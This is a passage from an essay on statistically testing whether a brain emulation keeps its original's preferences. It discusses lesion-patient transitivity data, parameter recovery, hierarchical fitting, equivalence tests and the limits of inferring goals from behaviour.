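Yu and colleagues conclude that the patients' preferences are "without exception, fundamentally transitive". They have good evidence against the idea that the patients had only learned a separate response to each pair, without ranking the options. Only 5% of all possible sets of ten percentages satisfy the triangle inequalities, so arbitrary responses would rarely satisfy them.

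The evidence against milder or noisier forms of intransitivity is much weaker. Noise pulls every percentage towards 50%, and if all of them lie between a third and two thirds, the inequality can't fail, because the left side is at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. One patient's percentages for artworks all fell between 53% and 73%, so passing was weak evidence that the patient had a ranking. Noise can also hide a real cycle. If the intransitive chooser with rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 tossed a coin on half the trials, the rates would become 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, which just pass.

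The patient who came closest to failing (p = 0.05) chose steadily, picking their favourite gamble over the second all 15 times, the second over the third 14 times, and the favourite over the third 13 times, which gives 1.07 on the left side of the inequality. So healthy people may have failed the test, and patients passed it, partly because the healthy people chose more steadily.

Fifteen repetitions are also few, as the researchers acknowledge, but they stopped there to limit the burden on older and brain-injured participants. By a rough calculation, a test of three pairs with true choice rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 would miss the violation of transitivity more than half the time. Even if a perfect test found no intransitive chooser among 13 patients, as many as one in five such patients could still be intransitive.

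### From patients to an emulation

An emulation with a fault confined to the ventromedial frontal lobe might well behave like these patients, with coherent but less stable preferences. Yu and colleagues suggest that preferences survive the damage because several brain regions contribute to valuing things and the undamaged ones compensate. But a scan could lose detail throughout the brain, leaving no intact region to compensate. The patients would then be a poor guide to the emulation's behavior.

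If an emulation clearly failed the triangle inequality, a researcher should doubt any θ fitted to its choices. The failure would not show that the copying had gone wrong, because the original person might have failed in the same way. Some healthy people do, most often when choosing between gambles.

None of the lesion studies could compare patients' choices before and after the damage, because nobody had recorded the earlier choices. The studies instead compared patients with other people, whose tastes differ anyway. A patient who had loved abstract art and now preferred landscapes would pass a consistency test as easily as before. If the damage changed patients' tastes in different directions, the group average might not change at all.

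The classic case histories include an informal baseline. In *Economic and social values in the brain*, Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) describe a striking change in the personality of EVR, a patient who after frontal damage took hours to decide where to dine and lost his savings in a business with a man his family and friends had warned him about. Calling the change striking depends on knowing what he was like before.

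Results from group experiments on specific preferences are less clear. Messimeris and colleagues review some studies in which patients with ventromedial damage discounted delayed rewards more steeply or took more risks, and others that found no difference. They suggest that noisier choice may explain part of the disagreement, which is plausible because noise can look like a change of preference in either direction, as it did on the price lists.

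A researcher could compare an emulation's average rates with the original's, pair by pair. Pooling the two sets of answers can expose a difference in preferences under GARP, but not under the mixture model. If the original and the emulation each fit that model, their combined answers fit it too, even if they rank the charities in opposite orders.

A researcher could easily measure the emulation's rates by restoring it to the same saved state and asking the same question thousands of times without tiring it. Having few answers from the original would limit the comparison. If the original chose charity A over charity B on 9 of 15 trials, their true rate could plausibly be about 25 percentage points above or below 60%. With 100 answers before the scan, the margin would be about 10 points.

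## How well the parameters are recovered

A hundred answers to the same question give a choice rate to within about 10 percentage points. A fitted λ or θ depends on many such rates, so its margin of error is harder to guess. Researchers measure it by parameter recovery: they simulate choices from known parameters, refit the model, and check whether the estimates match the known values. The choices have to be simulated because nobody knows a real person's true λ.

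### The steps of a recovery study

1. The researcher fixes the experiment, including every offer and how often it appears.
2. They choose true values for the parameters, usually from the range that real people show.
3. A computer uses the model to work out the probability of each choice and draws a random answer with that probability.
4. The researcher fits the model to the simulated answers as if they came from a person.
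5. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times and compare the fitted values with the true ones.

For example, a simulated person can keep $6 or give x dollars to a charity, and gives with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(x − θ))).

In this rule, θ is the indifference point in dollars. With θ = 10 and λ = 2, the person gives 12% of the time when x is $9 and 88% of the time when x is $11. The experiment makes each offer 50 times. In one simulated session with these parameters, the person gives 5 times at $9 and 46 times at $11, and the fitted values are λ = 2.32 and θ = $9.95. In another session with the same parameters, the person gives 9 times at $9 and 44 times at $11, and the fitted values are λ = 1.75 and θ = $9.86.

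Studies report up to four results:

- Bias is the average difference between fitted and true values. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so a fit with no bias can still be inaccurate.
- Error is the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction.
- The correlation between true and fitted values shows whether simulated people with a higher true λ also get a higher fitted λ.
- The correlation between fitted parameters comes from repeated simulations with the same true values. If a high fitted λ usually comes with a low fitted risk aversion, the data fix a combination of the two better than either one.

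These results describe the best case, because the same model usually generates the choices and fits them. A model that leaves something out can fit well and still get preferences wrong. *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) compares an ordinary logit model with one in which travellers have imperfect information about journey times. In an experiment calibrated to Canadian travel data, the two models fitted about equally well, but the imperfect-information model came closer to the true preferences over uncertain travel time.

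A recovery study also cannot detect the confound between precision and the overall strength of motivation, because the simulation and the fit use the same convention to fix the model's scale. Van Maanen and Miletić point out that models of this kind need such a convention.

### Detecting a change in one person

A high correlation between true and fitted values can be misleading, because it depends on how much people differ as well as on how accurately each person is measured. If λ varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, and fitted values typically miss the true ones by 0.31, the correlation is 0.96. Among people whose λ varies with a standard deviation of only 0.3, the same experiment gives a correlation of 0.70, although it measures each person just as accurately. (CCEI scores were unreliable for a similar reason, since most participants were about equally consistent.) A high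 correlation shows that an experiment can rank people who differ a lot, but comparing an emulation with its original depends on the error for one person.

In the charity example, the standard error of λ after 100 choices is 0.31 when λ is 2. If the emulation's λ is 1.5, its standard error is 0.26. The standard error of the difference is √(0.31² + 0.26²) = 0.40, so a fall from 2 to 1.5 is only 1.2 standard errors. The emulation would make about 18 stray choices in a hundred, compared with the original's 12. A test that requires two standard errors would miss this fall about three times in four.

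With 400 choices per session, the standard errors halve, so the same fall is 2.5 standard errors. The test would then detect it about 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 500 choices per session.

The indifference point is easier to measure than λ. After 100 choices, its standard error is 0.15 for the original and 0.17 for the emulation, so a shift must be about 0.46 units, or 46 cents, to reach two standard errors. A shift of that size means valuing a dollar for the charity at 57 cents instead of 60. λ would have to fall by about 0.8, or 40%, to reach the same threshold. A session of this length could therefore detect a small change in the person's preferences but miss a fairly large change in how reliably they act on them.

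An emulation could answer as many questions as the researcher liked, which would remove its share of the error but not the original's. With 100 choices from the original and an unlimited number from the emulation, the fall from 2 to 1.5 is 1.6 standard errors. The original would need to make about 150 choices before the scan for the fall to reach two standard errors, and about 300 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

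### Where the offers should lie

These figures assume well-placed offers. The next table shows the standard errors after 100 choices with λ = 2, when half the offers lie a given distance above θ and half the same distance below it.

| Distance from θ | Chance of picking the better option | Standard error of λ | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | no estimate possible | 0.10 |
| $0.50 | 73% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
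| $1 | 88% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| $2 | 98% | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Offers at the indifference point give the best estimate of θ but no information about λ, because people choose each option half the time whatever the value of λ. The best offers for estimating λ are ones where the person picks the better option about 92% of the time, which here means offers $1.20 from θ. Easier choices are less useful because almost everyone gets them right. If every offer were $3 from θ, the simulated person would pick the better option every time in most sessions of 100 choices. The likelihood would then keep rising as λ grew, so the fit would give no finite estimate of λ.

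The researcher has to know θ to place the offers, and the emulation's θ may have changed. If it had risen by $1, the $9 offer would be $2 below the emulation's indifference point and the $11 offer would be exactly at it. The standard error of the emulation's λ would then be about 0.55 instead of 0.31. A pilot session could locate the original's indifference point, and spreading offers around it would allow for some change in θ.

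In choices under risk, a badly chosen set of gambles can harm parameter recovery much more. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, give an example in which two very different people look the same. They write utility as x^α, where α is 1 − r. In one pair, gamble A pays 18 with a 37% chance and otherwise 41, while gamble B pays 8 with a 2% chance and otherwise 56. In another, C pays 27 with a 76% chance and otherwise 47, while D pays 29 with a 12% chance and otherwise 45. A risk-averse person with α = 0.8 and λ = 0.12 and a risk-seeking person with α = 1.2 and λ = 0.0188 both pick B 74% of the time and D 63% of the time.

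The model is still identified, because the two people's rates are not exactly equal. But no realistic number of choices from these pairs would be enough to distinguish the two people. Psychologists call this problem empirical underidentification.

Olschewski and colleagues then ran recovery studies with 60 choices, a typical number for real experiments. They set λ so that about 80% of choices went to the gamble with the higher utility, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. They compared three sets of gambles:

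- a random set
- a set from earlier studies, which leaves out pairs where one gamble is better in every respect and pairs with very unequal average payoffs
- a new "switching" set, in which the better gamble of every pair changes at some α between 0.2 and 2.8

| Set of gambles | Average error in α | Fits more than 0.2 from the true α | Average overestimate of λ | Average error in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
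| Random | 46% | 72% | over 400% | 447% |
| Earlier studies | 21% | 42% | over 100% | 168% |
| Switching | 12% | 17% | about 40% | 76% |

An error of 0.2 in α is enough to make a risk-averse person look risk-neutral. With the random set, about 35% of fits were off by at least that much in the wrong direction. λ was estimated poorly even with the switching set. When the true λ was 0.40, the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.10 to 1.64, so an emulation whose precision had halved could easily appear to have become more precise.

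When Olschewski and colleagues compared 60 different pairs with 15 pairs shown four times each, the different pairs did as well or better, and their advantage was greater for λ than for α. Varied pairs are therefore better for estimating λ in a model that the researcher already trusts, although repeating questions seems the obvious way to measure consistency. Repetition has other uses, such as the test of transitivity that Yu and colleagues ran on patients with frontal damage.

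### Parameters that trade off

The large errors in λ arise partly because the best value of λ depends on α. *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies* explains that this happens because the logistic function takes in values that the power function has already transformed. Raising α from 0.8 to 1.2 stretches the differences in utility, so a much lower λ gives similar choices. In the simulations by Olschewski and colleagues, the correlation between the fitted α and λ was about −0.70, and it was even stronger with more data (900 choices).

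Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that any model that joins a value function to a probabilistic choice rule is especially likely to have this problem. They found strong correlations between parameters in a standard model of risky choice and in models of how people sort objects into categories and recall lists of words. In their simulations, the correlations made it harder to detect differences between groups or to link a parameter to anything outside the model. It helped to change the error part of the model, for example by letting the parameters vary from choice to choice, as in a random parameter model, or by using a constant error.

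A different remedy keeps the softmax rule but puts utility differences on a common scale before applying it. Olschewski and colleagues tested four ways of doing this:

- rescaling the expected utilities of all the gambles to run from 0 to 1
- rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1
- converting each expected utility back into money
- dividing each difference by a measure of how widely the utilities of the payoffs vary

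All four methods greatly weakened the correlation and made the estimates of λ much more accurate. Dividing by the spread worked best for the switching set, where it reduced the average error in λ from 76% to 24%. None consistently improved the estimates of α, and with the switching set the first method raised the average error in α from 12% to 26%. The two methods that rescale to a range of 0 to 1 also make the estimates depend on which gambles the set contains. That would distort a comparison between the original and the emulation, but only if they answered different questions.

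Olschewski and colleagues also estimated that reducing the average error in α to 5% takes about 180 choices from the switching set. With 180 choices and a common scale, the average error in λ is 14%. Reducing it to 10% takes 300 choices, and reducing it to 5% takes about 900. These errors are for one session, and a comparison combines the errors of two. By a rough calculation, with 300 choices each from the original and the emulation, λ would have to change by about a third for the difference to reach two standard errors.

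Parameters in learning models can trade off in a similar way. In a simulation in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), when the true learning rate was above 0.5, the average fitted rate depended mainly on how noisy the simulated choices were and hardly at all on the true rate. The estimates of noise had almost no bias. An emulation that had only become noisier could therefore seem to learn at a different speed, and a researcher who trusted both estimates would report two faults when there was only one.

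Adding parameters tends to make recovery worse. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, tested recovery for the best-scoring utility function of each size from one to nine parameters. The correlation between true and fitted values fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. The researchers used the seven-parameter function for their results because it scored best overall, and its correlation was 0.63.

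### Eleven models of choices over time

Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, tested 11 models of choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The simplest include the exponential and hyperbolic models, which have a precision parameter and a discount rate k, which is how fast a reward loses value with delay. A reward x after a delay t is worth x × exp(−kt) in the exponential model and x / (1 + kt) in the hyperbolic model.

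They first fitted every model to data from three earlier experiments to find realistic parameter values. For each model and experiment, they drew 100 parameter combinations from those fits, simulated 100 sets of answers from each, and refitted the model to every set separately. That made 330,000 simulated sets.

- The first experiment was a standard questionnaire with 27 items, which researchers have used widely to study addiction and self-control. For the exponential and hyperbolic models, the correlations between true and fitted values were between 0.33 and 0.51.
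- The second experiment had 380 items, which paired $100 now with every combination of 20 larger amounts and 19 delays. For the same two models the correlations were between 0.85 and 0.98.
- The third had 300 items, which the experimenters had tailored to each participant to bring out particular effects. Recovery was worse for nearly every model, and five of the 11 had at least one parameter with a negative correlation.

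The third result shows that tailoring helps only if it aims to measure the parameters. Ballard and colleagues suspect that the items were too lopsided, because in two of the three groups of items most participants chose the same option at least 85% of the time. They think recovery could improve with procedures that pick each new offer to be as informative as possible given the answers so far, but they did not test any.

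The additive utility model, which subtracts a penalty for delay from the utility of the money, described people best overall across the three experiments, but its parameters were not the most trustworthy. Even with 380 items, the fitted values of at least one of its four parameters were almost unrelated to the true ones (a correlation below 0.1). A researcher who chose the best-fitting model to compare an original with an emulation could therefore end up interpreting a number that meant very little.

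Ballard and colleagues also fitted the models to the real answers from the third experiment, separately for each of its three groups of items. If the parameters measured stable traits, a person's value from one group of items should predict their value from another. Only 21 of the 111 correlations between groups were distinguishable from zero. People's parameters may have changed with the type of question, or the estimates may have been too noisy to agree. Ballard and colleagues say the poor recovery prevents a firm conclusion. A test of an emulation should therefore use exactly the questions the original answered, because different questions could produce different fitted parameters even if the emulation were perfect.

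### Blinded tests of response-time models

Simulated people always follow the model, so a harder test uses real people whose behaviour experimenters have deliberately changed. Gilles Dutilh and colleagues published such a test in 2019. They gave 17 research teams the same 14 datasets, each with two conditions of a two-choice task. The teams did not know what the organisers had manipulated and had to infer from the choices and response times whether the conditions differed in difficulty, caution, bias towards one answer or non-decision time.

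The teams mostly reached similar conclusions, although the choice of model and method made some difference, and many of the simpler methods did as well as the complicated ones. This somewhat supports using diffusion models to tell poorer evidence from less caution, which is close to the question about an emulation. But the teams knew which kinds of change to look for, and a copying error could affect behaviour in a way that nobody had listed.

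### Adding choices with known probabilities

Many decisions depend on what a person believes as well as what they want. Someone who refuses to donate to a vaccination charity may not care about the patients, or may doubt that the vaccine works, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone.

When a choice has stated probabilities, it doesn't depend on the person's own beliefs about how likely the outcomes are. *Adding Risky Choices* gives an example with three outcomes, where the worst has a utility of 0, the best has a utility of 1, and the middle one has an unknown utility u. The person chooses between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so a person who prefers the sure outcome has u above 0.5, whatever they believe about vaccines.

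A fuller study from the same project, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, July 2026), proves that choices with known probabilities identify both the utilities and the precision if the lotteries are varied enough. Helzner also simulated 100 decision-makers with known beliefs, utilities and precision. Replacing 25 of their 50 ordinary choices with choices between lotteries narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by only 0.8% and did not detectably improve the estimates of precision. Going from 25 to 50 ordinary choices reduced the error in precision by 27%, close to the 29% expected from doubling any sample. These results do not support the earlier claim in *Adding Risky Choices* that lottery choices dramatically improve the estimates of the utilities.

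The two findings are compatible. Identification means that an unlimited number of choices would reveal the utilities, but 25 choices between lotteries not designed to be informative reveal little. Helzner suggests that better-chosen lotteries might reveal more, such as a choice between the middle outcome for sure and an even chance of the best or worst outcome.

*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that even when only one utility function of a given kind represents a person's preferences, the functions that fit larger and larger sets of their choices need not converge to it. The paper proves that they do converge for many standard models when the outcomes are sums of money and the person always prefers more. This also holds for people who make mistakes, under conditions that include choosing their preferred option more than half the time.

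Helzner also fitted the simpler model, without the lotteries, to choices made by two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose which insurance claims to investigate and which gambles to take. He varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, and collected about 300 choices at each of five settings. Temperature had a clear effect on the fitted precision in two of the four combinations of language model and task, and Helzner treats the other two as inconclusive. Temperature also affected the written assessments on which the language models based their choices, so the test did not isolate noise at the last step. Still, the results suggest that 300 choices may not be enough to detect a change in noise even when the researcher knows that one has occurred.

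### What hierarchical fitting gains and hides

When each person has answered few questions, researchers often use hierarchical Bayesian fitting. The model assumes that everyone's parameters come from a common distribution, usually bell-shaped, and estimates that distribution along with each person's values. Someone whose few answers suggest an extreme λ gets an estimate closer to the group's average, because an extreme result from little data is more likely to be a fluke. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the estimate is

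w × (the person's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the group average), with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of true values across the group and SE is the standard error of the person's own estimate. The weight w has the same form as β in Khaw and colleagues' model of imprecise perception, where a person's estimate of a sum moves towards the usual sums.

Hierarchical fitting improves the estimates for typical members of the group. If the group's average λ is 2 and τ is 0.3, the typical error after 100 choices falls from 0.31 to about 0.22. Ballard and colleagues cite work showing that hierarchical fitting makes the parameters of the hyperbolic model more reliable, and they recommend it as a promising remedy.

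For an emulation, the same adjustment can hide the fault the researcher is looking for. Suppose that the original's λ is 2, the emulation's is 1.5, and the researcher fits the emulation as one more member of the group. On average, its estimate will be about 1.87 after 25 choices, 1.71 after 100 and 1.58 after 400, so with 100 choices a fall of 0.5 looks like a fall of about 0.3. The method assumes that the emulation is drawn from a population of healthy people, which is what the comparison is supposed to test.

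Hierarchical fitting can also produce a false difference. An unusually consistent person with λ = 3 who answered 100 questions before the scan would get an estimate of about 2.3. A perfect emulation that answered 10,000 questions would get almost exactly 3, because that much data outweighs the pull toward the group average. The copying would seem to have made the person more consistent.

Even fitting one person at a time has this effect if the researcher uses a Bayesian method with an informative prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. In Helzner's simulations, the estimates of precision moved towards the centre of the prior, most visibly when the true precision was high.

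Pooling is less of a problem when many people have answered under both conditions, as in the study of mental load by Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne, because the researcher can then estimate how much people usually change. A researcher with one original and one emulation has no such group. It is safer to use other people's data only to improve the estimates for the original, and to make the change between original and emulation a separate parameter with a wide prior. The researcher could then test the whole procedure in a recovery study, with the original's actual offers and number of answers, to find the smallest change the procedure would detect.

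## From a difference in parameters to a verdict on motives

Suppose the original answered enough questions before the scan, and the emulation has now answered the same ones. The researcher wants to know from the two sets of choices whether the emulation's motives have changed. No one has made this comparison. The procedure below extends methods that researchers use on people, but no source applies any part of it to emulations. The worked figures are invented.

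### Fitting the two choosers together

As in the recovery example, the chooser can keep $6 or give a larger sum to a charity, and θ is the gift size at which they are indifferent. Each chooser gets 100 trials at each of three gift sizes, $9, $10 and $11. The original gives 12, 50 and 88 times at those three sizes, and the emulation gives 5, 27 and 73 times.

The researcher fits all 600 choices together under four models, which differ in what they allow to change between the original and the emulation.

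| Model | Numbers to estimate | Best log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2 | −290.1 |
| λ changed | 3 | −290.0 |
| θ changed | 3 | −279.2 |
| Both changed | 4 | −279.2 |

Letting θ change improves the log-likelihood by 10.9, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 21.8, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. Letting λ change as well barely improves the fit further. The fitted θ rises from $10 to $10.50, so the emulation seems to value a charity's dollar at 57 cents, while the original valued it at 60.

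The table only ranks the four models against each other, so all four could be wrong. To check, the researcher compares the log-likelihood of the model fitted to the emulation with the highest any model could reach, by reproducing the emulation's three percentages exactly. Here the two agree to within 0.01. If the emulation had given 27, 5 and 73 times, the model would fall short by 33, because a softmax curve cannot dip in the middle. The fitting program would still report a θ of $10.66 and a λ of 1.12, but neither number would describe the emulation.

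### How much the original's own parameters move

The figure of 21.8 accounts only for chance variation within a session. People also change from day to day, so the researcher needs at least two sessions with the original before the scan, and can run the four-model comparison on those two sessions first. If θ appears to have changed between them, the same result for the emulation is much weaker evidence that it differs from the original.

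Studies that test people twice differ on how stable fitted parameters are. Over two weeks, *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* found excellent reliability for risk aversion and precision in a gambling task; in a separate learning task, it found good reliability for learning rates but only fair reliability for sensitivity parameters. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* found that most parameters in an advice-taking task had an intraclass correlation below 0.5, while decision noise reached 0.56.

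Low reliability can mean that the estimates are poor or that the people changed. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* tried to separate the two by simulating people whose parameters stayed fixed. The simulations showed that the method would have detected good reliability, but reliability in real participants was poor to moderate, so the paper concludes that their learning parameters had changed. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* says more cautiously that a volunteer's true motivation is unknown on both visits, so a difference may come from measurement error or from a real change, such as being more tired and more averse to effort the second time.

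Better statistical methods remove some of the apparent change in parameters between sessions. When *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* fitted both sessions in one model, average reliability rose from 0.43 to 0.64, which is a reason to fit the original's sessions and the emulation's together. The same study distinguishes consistency, which means that people keep their rank order, from agreement, which means that their parameter values stay the same. Only agreement matters for an emulation, because it is compared only with its original.

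In the example, sampling error gives the 50-cent difference in θ a standard error of about 11 cents. If θ also varies by about 20 cents from day to day in both the original and the emulation, the standard error rises to about 30 cents. The difference is then 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the two really differ.

Two sessions, however, measure day-to-day variation poorly. They give only one difference, so the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to thirty times it. Five sessions would narrow that range to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate. A researcher with only two sessions would have to rely on how much other people vary, and the original may vary by a different amount.

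### Showing that nothing changed

A test that finds no difference does not show that the emulation matches its original, because a short session can miss a real difference. To support a claim of sameness, the researcher first has to choose the largest changes that would not matter, say 25 cents in θ and a quarter of λ. They can then claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for each change lies entirely within its limits.

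With 300 choices from each, the interval for θ extends about 17 cents either side of the estimate, before allowing for daily variation. The emulation would pass on θ if the two fitted values were within 8 cents of each other. For λ, the interval extends 0.51 either side, just over the allowed margin of a quarter of λ, which is 0.5. The emulation would fail on λ even if the two fitted values were identical, because the estimate is too imprecise. It would take nearly 1,000 choices from each to have a good chance of passing. The same data could support "the same wants, as far as this task goes" and leave open whether the emulation chooses as reliably.

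No statistic can determine how much an emulation may acceptably differ from the original person. The person's own day-to-day variation is a natural guide, since a difference smaller than that gives little cause for concern. But if the person's generosity varies widely, this standard would be very loose, and the emulation could lose much of their usual generosity and still meet it.

### The argument from parameters to motives

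Suppose that the shift in θ survives all this. The argument that the emulation's motives have changed then runs as follows:

1. The same model describes how both choosers choose.
2. θ measures what a chooser wants.
3. λ measures how well a chooser turns wants into choices, which is a matter of cognition.
4. From the original to the emulation, θ changed and λ did not.
5. So the emulation's motives have changed and its cognition has not.

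The data bear only on the fourth statement. The first three are assumptions about what the model means, and each fails in some cases.

### Apathy, and noise that is not error

If an emulation becomes apathetic, its general loss of interest in money lowers the fitted λ just as noise does. The four-model comparison would then select "λ changed", and a researcher who assumes that λ measures cognition would wrongly report a cognitive fault.

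Van Maanen and Miletić warned that holding a parameter fixed can hide a real change. The charity model fixes the value of the chooser's own dollar, which apathy changes.

Economists often attribute the noise to influences the researcher cannot see, rather than to error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a standard model in which a person always takes the option they value most. That value includes a shifting component that the person knows and the researcher cannot see, so deliberate choices look random to the researcher. If the component follows a particular bell-like distribution, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly. A low λ would then mean that much of what influences the person's choices lies outside the model. An emulation with a lower λ might be more influenced by concerns that the offers do not mention,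 such as worry about its own situation.

### Misread amounts

The assumption that θ measures wants fails if the emulation takes in the amounts wrongly. Suppose it still values a charity's dollar at 60 cents, but reads every gift as 5% smaller than it is. A gift of $10.50 looks like $10, so its indifference point moves to $10.50. Its λ falls from 2 to 1.9, which no session of this length would detect. The result is the pattern in the table: θ changed, λ steady. The researcher would report altered motives, and the only fault would be in reading. (Imprecise perception of numbers, covered earlier, would also move θ, but it would usually lower λ enough to give a warning.)

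The same difficulty arises when the chooser learns from outcomes. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who tries several options with unknown chances of winning and gradually favours the ones that seem best. Suppose two options win 80% and 40% of the time, but the person fails to notice a quarter of the wins. The options then seem to them to win 60% and 30% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this person's choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased person who has the same starting beliefs and way of choosing, but whose options really do win 60% and 30% of the time. Someone who sees only the choices can therefore do no better than guess which person made them, however many choices they see.

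They also show when an experimenter can detect a bias better by manipulating the outcomes. If the experimenter makes the favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives it up. A person with confirmation bias, who explains away results that contradict what they expect, keeps choosing it. This does not reveal the person who misses wins, because they notice failures as well as anyone else does.

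Unlike the observer in that proof, a researcher testing an emulation knows the chances of winning, because the researcher sets them at 80% and 40%. The proof still matters when the researcher does not control the emulation's surroundings, or compares its behavior with how the original behaved in ordinary life.

### A new strategy

The emulation may also stop choosing in the way the model describes. Suppose it decides that taking turns is fair and gives on every second question, so that over the session it gives 50 times out of 100 at every offer. The softmax model reproduces those percentages perfectly with λ = 0, so it passes the check on the fit, and the emulation appears to choose by coin toss. The order of its answers would reveal the rule, because it switches 299 times over 300 questions, while a coin-tosser would switch about 150 times.

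Changes of strategy are a known problem in people. *Barriers and solutions to the adoption of translational tools for computational psychiatry* warns that people who repeat a learning task may rely more on habit and start with firmer expectations, so the model may not capture the same process each time.

An emulation may also need time to get used to answering through a new interface. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what someone wants while that person is still learning to get it. They prove guarantees for some kinds of learner and some methods of inference, and show that none is possible in other cases. For an emulation, the safest course would be to discard the sessions from before its answers settled.

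### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the split

Extra checks could deal with each of these cases, but a theorem about inferring goals from behaviour implies that behaviour could never supply all of them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. In the terms used so far, θ belongs to the reward function and λ to the planner.

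"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" supposes that an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. It proves that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. So a person's behaviour is compatible with their wanting anything at all. Someone trying to serve the person's wishes on this basis could not rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

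Most people would reply that some of these explanations are absurd and that we should choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test that reply by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces their behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
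- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action they want least.

Each of these explanations can be written as the behaviour itself plus a few extra instructions. Any sensible explanation also has to generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible.

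Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation we would call reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. They point out that a reasonable account of a person must say how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, between cultures and even with themselves, and that nobody has found a simple rule for extracting goals from behaviour.

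There is serious reason to doubt this conjecture, because even a long explanation can be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program that generates their behaviour might work by storing the goals and the imperfections, and the absurd explanations would then be slightly longer. A parallel argument would also be a problem for physics, since one could say that there are no laws and that the whole history of the universe is just the starting condition, yet physicists still trust simplicity.

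I would not rest much on that escape.

Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, it would be only a few symbols shorter than its reversed version, which is a small difference on which to decide what someone wants. The parallel with physics is also loose, because physicists mostly need to predict events, and the rival explanations all predict a person's behaviour equally well. They differ only on what the person wants, which is what we need to know about an emulation.

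Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. The softmax model has such assumptions built in. It assumes that λ is positive, which rules out the reversed explanation, and that the chooser sees the amounts as they are shown on the screen.

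### Two readings of the same emulation

An appendix to their paper describes a case close to that of an emulation. An outside agent can override a person by manipulation, drugs or brain surgery, which changes how the person behaves. Two explanations fit everything the person does. Either the person is rational throughout and wants something different after the override, or the person wants the same thing throughout but behaves after the override in a way that no longer serves it.

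If we extend their example by replacing the override with the scan, the emulation in the table has the same two readings.

| | Altered motives | Impaired cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a charity's dollar | 57 cents | 60 cents |
| How a gift of $10.50 looks | $10.50 | $10 |
| Gives at $9, $10 and $11 (λ = 1.9) | 5%, 28%, 72% | 5%, 28%, 72% |

Each interpretation changes one number from the original, so neither is simpler. A researcher could decide between them by assuming that a chooser who reads $10.50 as $10 has made a mistake and wants its choices to depend on the true sum. Almost everyone would accept this assumption, and it gives the researcher a reason to test how the emulation reads dollar amounts.

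The harder case is an emulation that reads and repeats every sum correctly, yet gives the charity's dollars 5% less weight when it chooses. We could call the lower weight a bias, like the effect of the social security digits, or the emulation's new level of concern for the charity. The verdict depends on whether a weight that the emulation would not notice or defend counts as part of what it wants. If we assumed that copying preserves wants, we would be calling the lower weight a bias before examining the case.

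### Learning the biases from data

An optimistic reply is that the assumptions can be weak. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated choosers who moved around small grid worlds with rewards on some squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, overconfident or too cautious. Each kind also had a noisy version. To get round the theorem, they assumed that a chooser plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the researcher knows what the chooser wants in some of the tasks or that the chooser is close to optimal.

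They scored each method by how much reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred goals, as a share of the most available.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the chooser is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the chooser follows a softmax rule | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with known goals in some tasks | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% |
| Learn the planner, with neither assumption | 3% |

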